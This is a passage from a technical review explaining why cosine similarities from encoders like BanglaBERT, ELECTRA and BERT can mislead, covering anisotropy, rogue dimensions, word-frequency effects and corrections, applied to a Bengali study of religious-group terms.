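Here h is the token's vector from the last layer, w is a list of weights shared by all tokens, and the sigmoid function turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The loss is −log D for an original token and −log(1 − D) for a replaced one. If the discriminator assigns the replacement "Muslim" a D of 0.9, the loss is 2.3, while a D of 0.1 gives a loss of 0.11. If the generator produces the original word, "Hindu", the token counts as original.

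BERT uses a last-layer vector to choose among 30,000 vocabulary entries, so the vector must contain a lot of information about which word fits. The discriminator computes only one number from each last-layer vector. When "Muslim" and "human" are both original, the correct answer is the same for both, so the task does not directly train the last layer to separate them, though it doesn't require their vectors to be similar either.

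ELECTRA can still be a good basis for a classifier. After fine-tuning, Clark and colleagues' discriminator averaged 85.1 on a set of English language tests, compared with 82.2 for a BERT model of the same size trained with the same amount of computation.

Rep and colleagues tested how well each layer's vectors capture the similarity of sentences. For each layer, they removed the layers above it, averaged that layer's token vectors into one vector per sentence, and fine-tuned the remaining network on sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity. Their score is the Spearman correlation multiplied by 100. In English, the ELECTRA discriminator improved gradually up to the ninth layer, where it scored 78.14, then dropped to 66.82 at the last layer. BERT and ELECTRA's generator did best at their last layers, scoring 82.74 and 82.57.

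The drop also appeared in discriminators for three other languages.

| Language | Discriminator, earlier layer | Discriminator, last layer | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 78.14 (ninth) | 66.82 | 11.32 |
| Korean | 72.27 (ninth) | 59.46 | 12.81 |
| German | 71.15 (seventh) | 56.22 | 14.93 |
| Spanish | 72.88 (eighth) | 61.73 | 11.15 |

The larger English discriminator did much worse, falling from 82.77 at layer 15 to 25.84 at layer 24. If BanglaBERT Large behaves the same way, its last layer would be an especially poor place to measure similarity.

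Rep and colleagues blame the replaced-word task. Even before fine-tuning, the discriminator's sentence representations were much less similar to BERT's in its last few layers than in its earlier ones. When they repeated the experiment with untrained networks, the discriminator behaved like the others, so its architecture is probably not the cause. There is an exception to the pattern, because the generator did drop at its last layer on a different task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another.

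If Khondoker and colleagues used BanglaBERT's last layer, their vectors may be poorly suited to cosine comparisons. mBERT was trained differently, by predicting missing words, which may explain some of the gap between its average cosine of 0.53 and BanglaBERT's 0.94. Rep and colleagues did not test Bengali, so this is an inference from their results on sentences in other languages to single Bengali words. Their scores measure how well cosines rank pairs, not how high the cosines are, so a poor score does not by itself explain a cosine of 0.94. Computing the same fourteen cosines at every layer of BanglaBERT would show whether only the last layer gives such high values.

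## Why unrelated words can score above 0.9

In many encoders, unrelated words score far above 0 because all the vectors have something in common that has little to do with any particular word. Khondoker and colleagues took an average cosine of 0.94 to mean that BanglaBERT treats religious and neutral words as alike, which would be a reasonable conclusion if unrelated words usually scored about 0.

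### What a shared component does to the cosine

Suppose that every word's vector is the sum of two parts. One part, m, is the same for all words. The other differs from word to word, has length 1 and lies at right angles to m. If the word-specific parts of two words are a and b, the dot product of the whole vectors is

(m + a)·(m + b) = |m|² + a·b

The other terms vanish because m is at right angles to a and b. Each whole vector has length √(|m|² + 1). Since a and b have length 1, a·b is simply the cosine between them, which can be written c. The cosine of the two words is then

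cos = (|m|² + c) / (|m|² + 1)

If m has length 4, two words with unrelated specific parts have a cosine of 16/17, or 0.94. Even two words whose specific parts point in opposite directions have a cosine of 15/17, or 0.88. Subtracting m from every vector leaves only the specific parts, a and b, and the cosine becomes 0 in the first case and −1 in the second.

| Word-specific parts | Cosine if m has length 1 | Length 2 | Length 4 |
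|---|---|---|---|
| Identical (c = 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Unrelated (c = 0) | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.94 |
| Opposite (c = −1) | 0 | 0.60 | 0.88 |

The same cosine can therefore reflect very different degrees of similarity, depending on the length of m. Two unrelated words have a cosine of 0.94 when m has length 4, but when m has length 1, two words have that cosine only if their specific parts have a cosine of 0.88.

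BanglaBERT's fourteen published cosines all fit within the range that a shared part of length 4 allows. With that length, the lowest cosine, 0.883 for "human" and "Muslim", would mean that the specific parts are almost opposite (c = −1.0), and the highest, 0.971 for "human" and "atheist", would mean that they are moderately similar (c = 0.5). These values of c are not estimates, because real vectors do not divide so neatly and the length of 4 is only an illustration, but they show how little we can learn from the fourteen cosines alone.

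### Anisotropy and the random-pair baseline

Vectors are isotropic if they spread evenly in all directions, and anisotropic if they crowd into some directions more than others. Ethayarajh measured anisotropy with a random-pair baseline, which is the average cosine of randomly chosen words from different contexts in the same model and layer:

B = average of cos(x, y) over random words x and y

The baseline B is about 0 for isotropic vectors. He estimated it from 1,000 random word vectors for each layer. In GPT-2, an early text-generating model, it was roughly 0.6 from layer 2 to layer 8, then rose to almost 1 in the last layer. In BERT it was also generally higher in the upper layers, but it was much higher in the next-to-last layer than in the last. The baseline in one layer therefore does not reliably indicate the baseline in another.

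Ethayarajh gives an example of how the baseline can reverse a conclusion. If the vectors for one word in different sentences have an average cosine of 0.95, the model seems to give the word nearly the same vector everywhere. But if random words average 0.99, the word's vectors are less alike than those of unrelated words, so the sentence must be affecting them a great deal.

He corrects for this by subtracting B from the measured cosine. This puts zero in the right place but does not correct the scale. With an m of length 4, two words with c = 0.5 have a cosine of 0.97. Subtracting the baseline of 0.94 leaves 0.03, which looks negligible. To recover 0.5, the difference has to be divided by the distance between the baseline and 1:

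c = (cos − B) / (1 − B)

This formula is exact only for the idealised vectors above. For real vectors, it is safer to report the share of random pairs with a lower cosine than the pair of interest. A pair at 0.97 might score higher than 60% of random pairs in one encoder and 99% in another.

The random words need the same treatment as the words being tested, including the same number of sentences averaged for each word. A baseline for "Muslim" and "human" should preferably use other nouns, because tokens drawn from running text include many full stops and words like "the".

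### When one coordinate supplies most of the cosine

A shared component can be spread over all the coordinates of a vector or concentrated in a few. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, distinguished the two cases by splitting the cosine into one contribution per coordinate. The contribution of coordinate i is

CCᵢ(u, v) = uᵢvᵢ / (|u| |v|)

The cosine is the sum of these contributions. For u = (1, 2, 2) and v = (2, 1, 2), they are 2/9, 2/9 and 4/9, so the cosine is 8/9.

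They averaged each coordinate's contribution to the cosine over 500,000 random pairs of tokens from English Wikipedia, in BERT and three other models. If all 768 coordinates contributed equally, each would supply 0.13% of the average cosine. In BERT's eleventh layer, where the average cosine was 0.506, a single coordinate supplied 88.4% of it and the next largest supplied 0.3%. The most extreme case was the eleventh layer of XLNet, another language model, where one coordinate supplied 99.6% of an average cosine of 0.981. In word2vec's static embeddings, the average cosine was only 0.13 and the largest coordinate supplied 3.1% of it.

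Timkey and van Schijndel call these dominant coordinates rogue dimensions. A coordinate with the same large value in every vector, like m in the example above, would raise all the cosines without changing their order much. But rogue dimensions also vary from token to token, so they can change which pairs look most similar.

Suppose words A and B each have a rogue coordinate of 4 and a specific part of length 1, and their specific parts are unrelated. Their cosine is 0.94. Word C has the same specific part as A but a rogue coordinate of 1, so the cosine of A and C is (4×1 + 1)/(√17 × √2), or 0.86. A therefore has a higher cosine with the unrelated B than with C, even though A and C differ only in the rogue coordinate.

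Timkey and van Schijndel removed the coordinate that contributed most to the cosines, recomputed the cosines, and measured how much of the variation in the original values the new ones explained. In BERT, the new cosines explained 89% of the variation in the first layer, 34% in the sixth and 4.6% in the eleventh. A ranking of word pairs from the eleventh layer therefore depends almost entirely on one coordinate out of 768. In GPT-2's eleventh layer, the figure was 97% after removing one coordinate, but 35% after removing three.

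Rogue dimensions seem to respond mainly to full stops and to a token's position. In layers 2 to 11 of GPT-2, pairs of tokens that each came first in their text had an average cosine above 0.99, while pairs from other positions averaged 0.62. Feeding in each word on its own would put them all in the same position, which could raise all the cosines.

These coordinates may have little effect on the model's output. Timkey and van Schijndel set one coordinate at a time to zero and measured how much the model's word predictions changed. In the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, the coordinates that dominated the cosine had almost no effect on the predictions. The mismatch was smaller in BERT. However, other research has found that disabling a few unusually large coordinates can noticeably damage a model.

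### A few coordinates or the whole space?

Timkey and van Schijndel conclude that anisotropy comes from a few coordinates rather than from the whole vector space. After they removed five coordinates, the average cosine similarity between random tokens was at most 0.25 in every layer of the four models.

Multilingual BERT does not fit this account. Rajaee and Pilehvar (2021), in *An Isotropy Analysis in the Multilingual BERT Embedding Space*, applied the same split to its last layer in English, Spanish, Arabic, Turkish, Sundanese and Swahili. Random tokens had average cosines between 0.24 and 0.27, but the largest coordinate contributed at most 4.1% of the total. The shared component is therefore spread over many coordinates, and removing one or two would leave most of it.

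Both studies found a rogue dimension in English BERT, but their estimates of its contribution to the average cosine differed. In the last layer, Rajaee and Pilehvar found that it contributed 38.5% of an average cosine of 0.34, while Timkey and van Schijndel found that it contributed 68.6% of an average of 0.37. The studies sampled different texts, which may explain some of the difference. Both patterns evidently exist, so a researcher has to check which one an encoder has before choosing a correction.

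Researchers also disagree about whether anisotropy is a fault. *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence that it may arise from the way these networks mix information between tokens, and that spreading vectors perfectly evenly across directions is not always compatible with sorting texts into classes. In the paper's experiments, training changed the model mainly along a small number of directions taken from the model's own activity. If they are right, an encoder with a high baseline cosine may still be a good basis for a classifier, even though its raw cosines are hard to interpret.

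### Nineteen encoders compared

The broadest recent evidence comes from *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (Parupudi, 2026), which tests 19 similarity measures on 19 encoders and seven datasets of sentence pairs. For most of the older encoders, including BERT and ELECTRA, it averages the token vectors of each sentence. It then uses Spearman rank correlation to check how well each measure's ranking of the pairs agrees with the datasets' labels.

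Parupudi groups 19 encoders by how much of their vectors' total variance (their spread around the average) lies in the single most variable coordinate. The nine encoders with more than 1% there count as anisotropic, and the other ten count as well spread. The best alternative to cosine raised the average correlation by 0.055 on the anisotropic encoders, from 0.324 with cosine, but by only 0.001 on the well-spread ones. The improvement tended to be larger the more variance an encoder had in that one coordinate, with a rank correlation of 0.86 across all 19.

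Parupudi tested whether a few dominant directions cause the problem by removing the ten directions along which each encoder's vectors vary most. On the anisotropic encoders, cosine's average correlation rose from 0.324 to 0.417, and the alternatives lost 87% of their advantage. Removing ten random directions reduced the advantage by only 10%, so the improvement did not come simply from having fewer dimensions. Parupudi does not call this proof of a cause, because removing a direction also removes any useful information in it.

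The table lists seven of the encoders. RoBERTa is a retrained version of BERT, and the last two were trained specifically to make cosine similarity reflect similarity in meaning.

| Encoder | Average cosine of random sentences | Variance in the largest coordinate | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.996 | 41.1% | Anisotropic |
| RoBERTa | 0.954 | 8.4% | Anisotropic |
| ELECTRA | 0.907 | 10.1% | Anisotropic |
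| BERT | 0.549 | 1.5% | Anisotropic |
| mBERT | 0.445 | 0.5% | Well spread |
| Multilingual E5 Large | 0.707 | 0.2% | Well spread |
| all-MiniLM-L6 | 0.018 | 0.4% | Well spread |

In this study, "well spread" means that no coordinate dominates, and some well-spread encoders still have a high baseline. In Multilingual E5 Large, random sentences have an average cosine of 0.707, yet cosine ranks pairs as well as any alternative. A high baseline makes individual cosines misleading, but it doesn't necessarily make comparisons between them unreliable.

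### Does this explain the Bengali numbers?

For random sentences, Parupudi's average cosine is 0.907 with ELECTRA and 0.445 with mBERT, a gap of 0.46. The Bengali study has a similar gap of 0.41 for its fourteen word pairs, which average 0.94 with BanglaBERT, an ELECTRA encoder, and 0.53 with mBERT. BanglaBERT's much higher cosines could therefore reflect a difference between the two kinds of encoder that has nothing to do with religious or neutral words.

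That is the most likely explanation, but the evidence for it is indirect. Parupudi tested mostly English encoders on short texts, and sentence averages can behave quite differently from single words. Bihani and Rayz (2021), in *Low Anisotropy Sense Retrofitting (LASeR)*, compared 1,000 randomly chosen words and found a low average cosine in ELECTRA, whose word vectors formed dense but well-separated clusters.

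Both results can be true because averaging can give sentences nearly identical vectors even when many of their words have different ones. Suppose half of an encoder's token vectors are (1, 0) and half are (0, 1). Two random tokens have a cosine of either 1 or 0, so the average is 0.5. But a sentence with equal numbers of both has an average vector of (0.5, 0.5), and any two such sentences have a cosine of 1.

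Nastase and Merlo (2025), in *Testing the assumptions about the geometry of sentence embedding spaces*, compared words within the same sentence and found that the words' cosines were higher and less varied in ELECTRA than in multilingual BERT. This may be the closest comparison if Khondoker and colleagues fed in each Bengali word alone, because every word then had the same context, the two special markers. But Nastase and Merlo tested other languages, and their sentences gave each word far more context than two markers do.

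The evidence on mBERT is mixed too. Rajaee and Pilehvar found a lower baseline in mBERT than in English BERT, as did Parupudi. But Garí Soler and Apidianaki (2021), in *Let's Play Mono-Poly*, compared random words in several languages and found higher cosines in mBERT than in monolingual models. *Capacity Constraints and the Multilingual Penalty for Lexical Disambiguation* (2026) also reports that the tokens of a sentence lie closer together in multilingual models than in monolingual ones at the same depth. So we can't assume that any multilingual encoder would give Bengali cosines as low as mBERT's.

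BanglaBERT does not seem to have a published random-pair baseline. One could easily measure it by drawing a few hundred Bengali nouns, turning them into vectors in the same way as the study's nine words, and averaging the cosines of random pairs. If the average were about 0.94, the fourteen cosines would give no reason to think that BanglaBERT confuses religious and neutral words, whereas an average of 0.6 would justify Khondoker and colleagues' use of "unexpectedly" to describe them.

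### Correcting the cosine

Researchers can reduce the effect of a shared component or a rogue dimension in several ways. The simplest is to average the vectors of a large sample of words and subtract this average from each vector. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026), which compares the anisotropy of six recent large language models, does this before computing cosines.

Sadab and Sakhawat (2026), in *Two Emojis of Difference*, tested the correction on Bengali, English and Hindi sentences with five commercial encoders. Before the correction, the average cosine between random sentences ranged from 0.149 to 0.700 across the encoders. Afterwards, it was within about 0.001 of zero in all five. They conclude that the original differences came entirely from a shared component. An encoder's original average also did not reliably predict how well a simple classifier could recognise emotions from its vectors,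 though five encoders are too few to settle this.

Subtracting the mean makes the vectors add up to zero, which forces the average dot product between different vectors close to zero in any large sample. An average near zero therefore doesn't show by itself that the correction has worked, because rogue dimensions can still determine which pairs score highest. Timkey and van Schijndel found that one to three coordinates still drove the differences between cosines in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet after they had subtracted the mean.

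Standardizing deals with this by also dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation, a measure of how much it varies from word to word:

zᵢ = (xᵢ − μᵢ) / σᵢ

Here μᵢ is the coordinate's average over the sample and σᵢ is its standard deviation. Every coordinate then varies by the same amount, so none can dominate. But a coordinate that originally varied very little gets as much weight as the others, even if its small differences are only noise.

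Timkey and van Schijndel tested the corrections on 4,577 pairs of English words that people had rated for similarity or relatedness. Standardizing worked best overall and improved agreement with the ratings everywhere except in BERT's early layers. After correction, the later layers matched the ratings about as well as the middle ones. Other researchers' poor results from late layers may therefore come partly from rogue dimensions, not from a loss of information about meaning. They did not test ELECTRA, so it is unclear whether this applies to the drop at its last layer.

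Another option is to subtract the mean and then remove the top principal components, which are the directions along which the vectors vary most. Unlike a rogue dimension, such a direction can combine many coordinates. Mu and Viswanath proposed this method in 2018 and suggested removing about one direction for every hundred coordinates, or seven for a vector of 768. Bihani and Rayz found that removing just one brought the average cosine between random words to 0 in every layer of BERT, ELECTRA, GPT-2 and XLNet.

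It is hard to know in advance how many directions to remove. In RoBERTa, Timkey and van Schijndel got better results from removing one than from removing seven, and in GPT-2's last layer no number helped significantly. The top directions can also contain useful information. On Parupudi's well-spread encoders, removing ten top directions lowered cosine's correlation with the labels by 0.014 on average. If the sample were mostly comments about religion, one of the top directions might be the difference between religious and neutral words, and removing it would erase what the researcher wanted to measure.

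All three of these corrections need a large and varied sample of words. If the mean came from only the nine words in the Bengali probe, the corrected vectors would sum to zero and, assuming they had equal lengths, their average pairwise cosine would be exactly −1/8, whatever the words meant. Removing the top seven directions as well would leave at most one direction, so every remaining cosine would be 1 or −1.

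Comparing ranks avoids the need for a sample. The researcher replaces each coordinate's value with its rank within the vector and computes the correlation between the two lists of ranks. For u = (100, 1, 2, 3) and v = (100, 3, 2, 1), the cosine is 0.9996 because the first coordinate is so much larger than the rest. The ranks are (4, 1, 2, 3) and (4, 3, 2, 1), and their correlation is only 0.2. The correlation would be −1 without the first coordinate, so the large value still has some influence, but a single large value would have much less in a vector of 768 coordinates.

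On Parupudi's anisotropic encoders, comparing coordinates by rank beat cosine by 0.053 on average, nearly as much as the best alternatives did. Timkey and van Schijndel found that ranks improved on raw cosine in every layer, though often by less than standardizing did. Ranks are less suited to a shared component spread over many coordinates, because if it largely determines the order of the coordinates in every vector, the ranks will agree even for unrelated words.

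A corrected cosine can also show what two words have in common. *Revisiting Cosine Similarity via Normalized ICA-transformed Embeddings* (Yamagiwa, Oyama and Shimodaira, 2024) centred and rescaled a set of static embeddings, then rotated them to make the new coordinates as independent as possible. Many of these coordinates had a recognisable theme. "Ultraviolet" and "light" had a cosine of 0.485, of which 0.296 came from a coordinate whose top words concerned the spectrum. The same method might show whether the similarity between "Muslim" and "human" comes from a coordinate for people, one for religion or many small contributions with no clear theme.

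### When training does not fix the cosine

Even without a shared component or a rogue dimension, a cosine may depend on a choice that doesn't affect a model's predictions. Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024) proved this in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* for some linear models of the kind used to recommend films or products. Such a model assigns a vector to each user and each item, and predicts the user's interest in the item from the dot product of their vectors.

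Suppose a user has the vector (2, 5) and two films have the vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1). The predicted scores are 7 and −3, and the films' cosine is 0. If we multiply the first coordinate of both films by 3 and divide the user's by 3, the films become (3, 1) and (3, −1), and the user becomes (2/3, 5). The scores are still 7 and −3, but the films' cosine is now 0.8. Applying the same change to the second coordinate instead would make the cosine −0.8.

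In general, the model multiplies two tables of numbers, A and Bᵀ, where each row of B is an item's vector. For any table D that rescales the coordinates separately,

(AD)(D⁻¹Bᵀ) = ABᵀ

The predictions depend only on the product, so they cannot be used to tell which D is right. Whether training determines D depends on how it penalizes large numbers. If the penalty applies to the product ABᵀ, every D is equally good. When the vectors have as many coordinates as there are items, one choice of D makes the cosine between any two different items zero. If the penalty applies separately to the users' and items' vectors, the cosines are unique, though Steck and colleagues leave open whether they are the best measure of similarity in meaning.

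Their proof covers only linear models. They expect similar or worse problems in deep networks but do not demonstrate them. However, BERT's last layer can be rescaled in the same way. It ends by multiplying each coordinate by a learned number and adding another. Doubling both numbers for one coordinate, and halving the weights that the classifier's head applies to it, would change the cosines between last-layer vectors but leave every predicted label the same. The labels alone therefore do not determine which scaling training settles on.

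Steck and colleagues suggest training a model directly on cosine similarity if people will use it to compare the model's embeddings, or standardizing the data before training. Neither BERT nor ELECTRA was pretrained to make cosine similarity match similarity in meaning.

Nastase and Merlo found that, in trained encoders, the cosine between two vectors for the same sentence could be a poor guide to how similarly they performed on language tasks. They represented each sentence by the vector of the marker at its start, the mean of its token vectors, or the vector of one random token. They then trained simple classifiers on each representation for 216 tasks. In ELECTRA, the marker vector and the mean vector were almost at right angles, but their average results were very similar on tasks about word forms, grammar and meaning. In RoBERTa, the same two vectors had a very high cosine, but their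 results differed widely.

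## How word frequency distorts comparisons between groups

The expected cosine between two unrelated words depends partly on how often they appeared in the encoder's training data, so a single baseline from random word pairs won't be accurate for every pair. This is a particular problem when comparing groups, because texts rarely mention two groups equally often.

### Why group names differ in frequency

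Wolfe and Caliskan (2021), in *Low Frequency Names Exhibit Bias and Overfitting in Contextualizing Language Models*, counted how often 3,757 American first names occur in copies or reconstructions of the training text of four language models. They labelled each name with a gender and with the racial group with which most of its bearers identified. In Wikipedia, which supplied much of BERT's training text, the median count is 28,455 for white men's names, 21,857 for Black men's names and 1,566 for Black women's names, about one-eighteenth of the figure for white men's names.

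The frequency of country names is just as uneven. Zhou, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2022), in *Richer Countries and Richer Representations*, found a correlation of 0.82 between a country's economic output and the frequency of its name in BERT's training text.

The larger group's name isn't always the more common one, since writers may leave out a majority's name when readers take it for granted. A researcher has to count how often "Muslim" and "Hindu" appear in Bengali web text to find out which is more common.

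### What frequency does to a cosine in BERT

Frequent words might have lower cosines because they have more varied meanings. Zhou, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity*, using word pairs that people had already judged. The first collection has 5,423 pairs of sentences that share a word, such as "carry", and experts had marked whether the word means the same in both. The team fitted separate regressions to the "same" and "different" pairs so that differences in human judgement could not produce the result. Each doubling of a word's frequency lowered the cosine between its two uses by about 0.01, after controlling for the number of dictionary senses, the form of the word and whether it was a noun.

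They then chose a cosine threshold of 0.8, which best reproduced the experts' labels. In the tenth of the examples with the most frequent words, people judged the meaning to be the same 54% of the time, but only 25% of the examples reached the threshold. A single threshold for all words was therefore much too strict for common ones.

The second collection is closer to a cosine probe because it pairs different words, such as "dance" and "sing", in sentences, with similarity ratings from 1 to 10. With the ratings held fixed, the cosine fell by 0.008 for each doubling of both words' frequencies. The effect is small. Ratings alone explained 30.5% of the variation in these cosines, and adding frequency raised this to 33.6%.

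An 18-fold difference in frequency is about 4.2 doublings. If the same slope holds for names, frequency alone would make BERT's cosine between two names as common as the median white man's about 0.03 lower than its cosine between two names as rare as the median Black woman's.

### Why common words spread out

A word's contextual embeddings form a cloud of points, one for each sentence it appears in. At the same distance from the origin, a wider cloud covers a broader range of directions, so points from wide clouds tend to lie at larger angles to each other. Zhou and colleagues took ten sentences for each of 39,621 words and measured the radius of the smallest sphere that contained the word's ten vectors. The radius had a correlation of 0.62 with the logarithm of the word's frequency.

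Zhou and colleagues' formal argument covers only two dimensions. It also assumes that as a word's cloud of embeddings grows, the cloud's edge stays against the vector it is compared with, so its centre turns away from that vector. This assumption builds in part of the result, and they acknowledge that the argument does not explain why a frequent word is less similar to itself across contexts.

Yamagiwa and Shimodaira (2024), in *Norm of Mean Contextualized Embeddings Determines their Variance*, found that in the middle layers of six models, the average squared length of a token's vectors varied little from token to token. A token whose vectors are more spread out must then have a shorter average vector, because its vectors partly cancel out. In the sixth layer of BERT, whose vectors have 768 dimensions, the average squared length is 494 for "once" and 486 for "winked", but the squared length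 of the average vector is 240 for "once" and 405 for "winked".

If all of a word's vectors have the same length, dividing the second figure by the first gives the average cosine between two uses of the word, which is 0.49 for "once" and 0.83 for "winked". For two different words whose average vectors have a cosine of 0.9, the average cosine between a use of one and a use of the other would be 0.75 if both words' vectors varied as much as those of "winked", and 0.44 if both varied as much as those of "once". Averaging each word's vectors over many sentences before computing the cosine should remove most of this difference, but not any effect of frequency on where the average vectors lie.

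In *Solving Cosine Similarity Underestimation between High Frequency Words by L2 Norm Discounting*, Wannasuphoprasit, Zhou and Bollegala (2023) suggest another cause. They found that the average vectors of frequent words are longer in BERT's last layer, and argue that dividing by these larger lengths lowers the cosine. But a cosine depends only on direction, so length alone cannot change it. Their correction, which adjusts the lengths according to frequency, still roughly halved the frequency effect, so it may be useful even if the explanation is wrong. They tested it only in English and on one model.

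### France, Haiti and the other countries

Zhou and colleagues applied these ideas to groups of people by comparing the 134 country names that BERT keeps as single tokens. They computed the cosine similarity between each name and all the others. France had a cosine of at least 0.7 with 21 countries, and Haiti with 59. The rarest tenth of the names had an average cosine of 0.610 with each other, compared with 0.582 for the most common tenth.

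The difference looks much larger in the first comparison than in the second, partly because the first counts cosines above a threshold. Suppose a country's 133 cosines follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.08. An average of 0.69 instead of 0.62 would nearly triple the number that reach 0.7, from about 21 to about 60.

Word frequency could make minority groups look interchangeable. In BERT, low frequency would tend to raise the cosine between the names of two small religious groups above the cosine between the names of two large ones, even if the encoder had learned equally clear distinctions among all four. A researcher might then conclude that the encoder lumps minorities together. Higher cosines caused by frequency can still do harm. A search program that treats any cosine above 0.7 as a match would return many more wrong countries for Haiti than for France.

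Frequency explained only about 8% of the variation in countries' average similarity to the others (a correlation of about 0.28). The rest must have other causes, perhaps geography or the topics that news reports associate with a country. France and Haiti therefore illustrate the effect, but nobody could predict the gap between them from frequency alone. When the team put all the names into identical sentences, the figure was 9%, so the choice of test sentences did not cause the relationship. But rare names may also appear in a narrower range of training texts, and the study could not separate that from rarity itself.

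The result also depends on how researchers construct the vectors. The team found that names BERT splits into pieces had higher cosines than whole names when they averaged the pieces, but lower cosines when they used the first piece. *Examining the Causal Effect of First Names on Language Models* (2023) reports the opposite pattern for people's names, finding that rare first names were less similar to each other than common ones in the last layer.

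A classifier can still tell rare words apart when the cosine between them is high. In *Frequency-based Distortions in Contextualized Word Embeddings*, Zhou, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2021) trained simple classifiers on one example of each of 1,000 words to recognise which word a BERT vector belonged to. The error rate was 3% for words that occurred between 100 and 1,000 times in BERT's training text, and 40% for words that occurred more than ten million times. Rare words were easier to recognise because each word's vectors lay close together.

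### Static embeddings show the opposite pattern

In static embeddings, frequent words tend to have higher cosine similarity to each other. In *Investigating the Frequency Distortion of Word Embeddings*, Valentini, Sosa and colleagues (2022) trained three kinds of embeddings on English Wikipedia and averaged the cosine similarities of 500 random word pairs for each combination of frequencies. Pairs of frequent words had the highest average in all three.

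To test whether frequent words have high cosines because they are closer in meaning, the team shuffled all the words in Wikipedia at random and retrained the embeddings. Shuffling preserves each word's frequency but destroys its contexts, so every pair should have had the same expected cosine. Frequent words still had high cosines with each other. This is stronger evidence that frequency distorts cosine than the BERT studies offer, because no difference in meaning or context could have survived the shuffling.

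A difference in word frequency can then be mistaken for prejudice. In *Negative Associations in Word Embeddings Predict anti-Black Bias Across Regions*, van Loon, Giorgi and colleagues (2022) trained static embeddings on tweets from 214 American metropolitan areas and measured how closely Black names were associated with unpleasant words. This measure correlated at 0.23 with residents' average score on a psychological test of implicit bias. When they controlled for how often Black names appeared relative to white ones, the association fell to 0.06 and was no longer statistically significant.

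Word frequency may make a minority group's rarer name seem too similar to other rare names in BERT and too different from them in word2vec. Researchers need to measure the direction of this effect in the model they are using before they can correct cosine similarity for it.

In the Bengali study, the lowest of BanglaBERT's fourteen cosines is for "human" and "Muslim", both probably common words, and the highest is for "human" and the probably rarer "atheist". This fits the BERT pattern. But in BanglaBERT Large, the "Muslim" pair has a higher cosine than the "atheist" pair. If the two encoders were trained on similar text, frequency alone cannot explain both results. A frequency slope like BERT's would also be far too small to explain the gap between the average cosines of BanglaBERT and mBERT.

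### Evidence from newer models

No one seems to have repeated the 2022 regressions on a recent encoder. Zhou, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Word Similarity*, restate the problem but again use BERT. Other recent work shows that frequency still affects the vectors but does not settle whether it raises or lowers the cosine.

Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, tested whether text-embedding models and large language models give common English words the same nearest neighbours. The neighbours matched more closely for more frequent words. This suggests that the random error in a word's vector is proportional to 1/√f, where f is the word's frequency, so a word four times as common has half the error. Cosine similarities for a rarely mentioned group's name may therefore vary more between models, which is a reason to test several.

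Frequency seems to matter less in at least one newer encoder, the multilingual EuroBERT. Bernas and colleagues measured how far each token's entry in the input table moved around its average late in training. In Pythia and SmolLM2, two families of text-generating models, frequent tokens tended to move less, and the correlation between frequency and movement was about −0.5. In EuroBERT, the correlation was −0.2 in the smaller version and 0.1 in the larger. Bernas and colleagues suggest that EuroBERT's balanced mix of languages may be one reason. They measured only the input table during training, so the spread of a word's vectors across sentences could still depend on frequency.

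The training algorithm may cause part of the effect. In *Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam*, Stollenwerk (2025) points out that Adam, a widely used algorithm for adjusting parameters, makes larger updates to rare words' vectors relative to those of common words. He argues that this contributes to anisotropy, and a modified version of Adam improved the embeddings in his experiments.

### How to match pairs on frequency

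The most direct remedy is to compare each pair of group names with unrelated words of the same frequencies. This requires counting the words in the encoder's training text, or in a similar collection if that text is not public. *FreqBLiMP* (2026) supports using a substitute. It took its word frequencies from an outside source, and language models still consistently gave lower probabilities to sentences with rarer words. For BanglaBERT, a large sample of Bengali web text would be a reasonable substitute.

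The researcher then draws several hundred control pairs for each test pair. If "Muslim" occurs 80,000 times and "Hindu" 20,000 times, one word in each control pair should occur about 80,000 times and the other about 20,000. Matching only the average log frequency would treat words with counts of 1,000 and 1,000,000 as equivalent to two words with counts of about 32,000, but Valentini and colleagues found that, in one kind of static embedding, words of similar frequency have high cosines and words of very different frequency have low ones.

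As with any random-pair baseline, the control words should be nouns and be processed in the same way as the group names. They should also split into the same number of tokens. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) uses only words that are a single token in every model tested. This is easy to do with ordinary nouns but may exclude the rarest group names.

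Suppose the names of two large groups have a cosine of 0.70 and the names of two small groups 0.74. If their matched control pairs average 0.66 and 0.70 respectively, both pairs of names are 0.04 above their controls, and the apparent difference between large and small groups disappears. If both sets of controls average 0.66, frequency does not explain the difference. But with only two pairs of names, the difference could still be due to something peculiar to one of the four words.

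With many word pairs, a regression can include both words' log frequencies alongside the type of group. Every type needs both common and rare names. If all the minority names are rare, the regression cannot separate the effect of rarity from that of minority status. Researchers should also report the cosines for names that haven't been matched on frequency, because a program that uses the encoder will process names at their actual frequencies.

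## What closeness in meaning does and does not record

If "Muslim" and "Hindu" still have a high cosine similarity after a researcher corrects for anisotropy and word frequency, that similarity reflects something about how people use the two words in text. It doesn't show that the encoder confuses the two groups, because words for rivals and opposites often appear in very similar text.

### Why rival groups get similar vectors

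The distributional hypothesis links meaning to context, and the training of word2vec shows how contexts end up as directions. Word2vec gives every word a target vector w, which researchers use for comparisons, and a separate context vector c. The model's probability of finding a particular context word near the target word is

p(c | w) = exp(c·w) / Σᵥ exp(v·w)

where the sum runs over the context vectors v of the whole vocabulary. Training raises this probability for words that really do occur together. As Hill, Reichart and Korhonen (2014), in *SimLex-999*, explain, each update moves a target vector towards the context vectors of its neighbours, so words that regularly occur in similar contexts move closer together. "Hindu" and "Muslim" both occur near "community", "family" and "minority", and training pulls them both towards those words.

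Training BERT to predict missing words has a similar effect. In "The mob attacked a ___ family", the in-group and out-group names are both plausible, so BERT has to learn to give both a high score from the same surrounding words.

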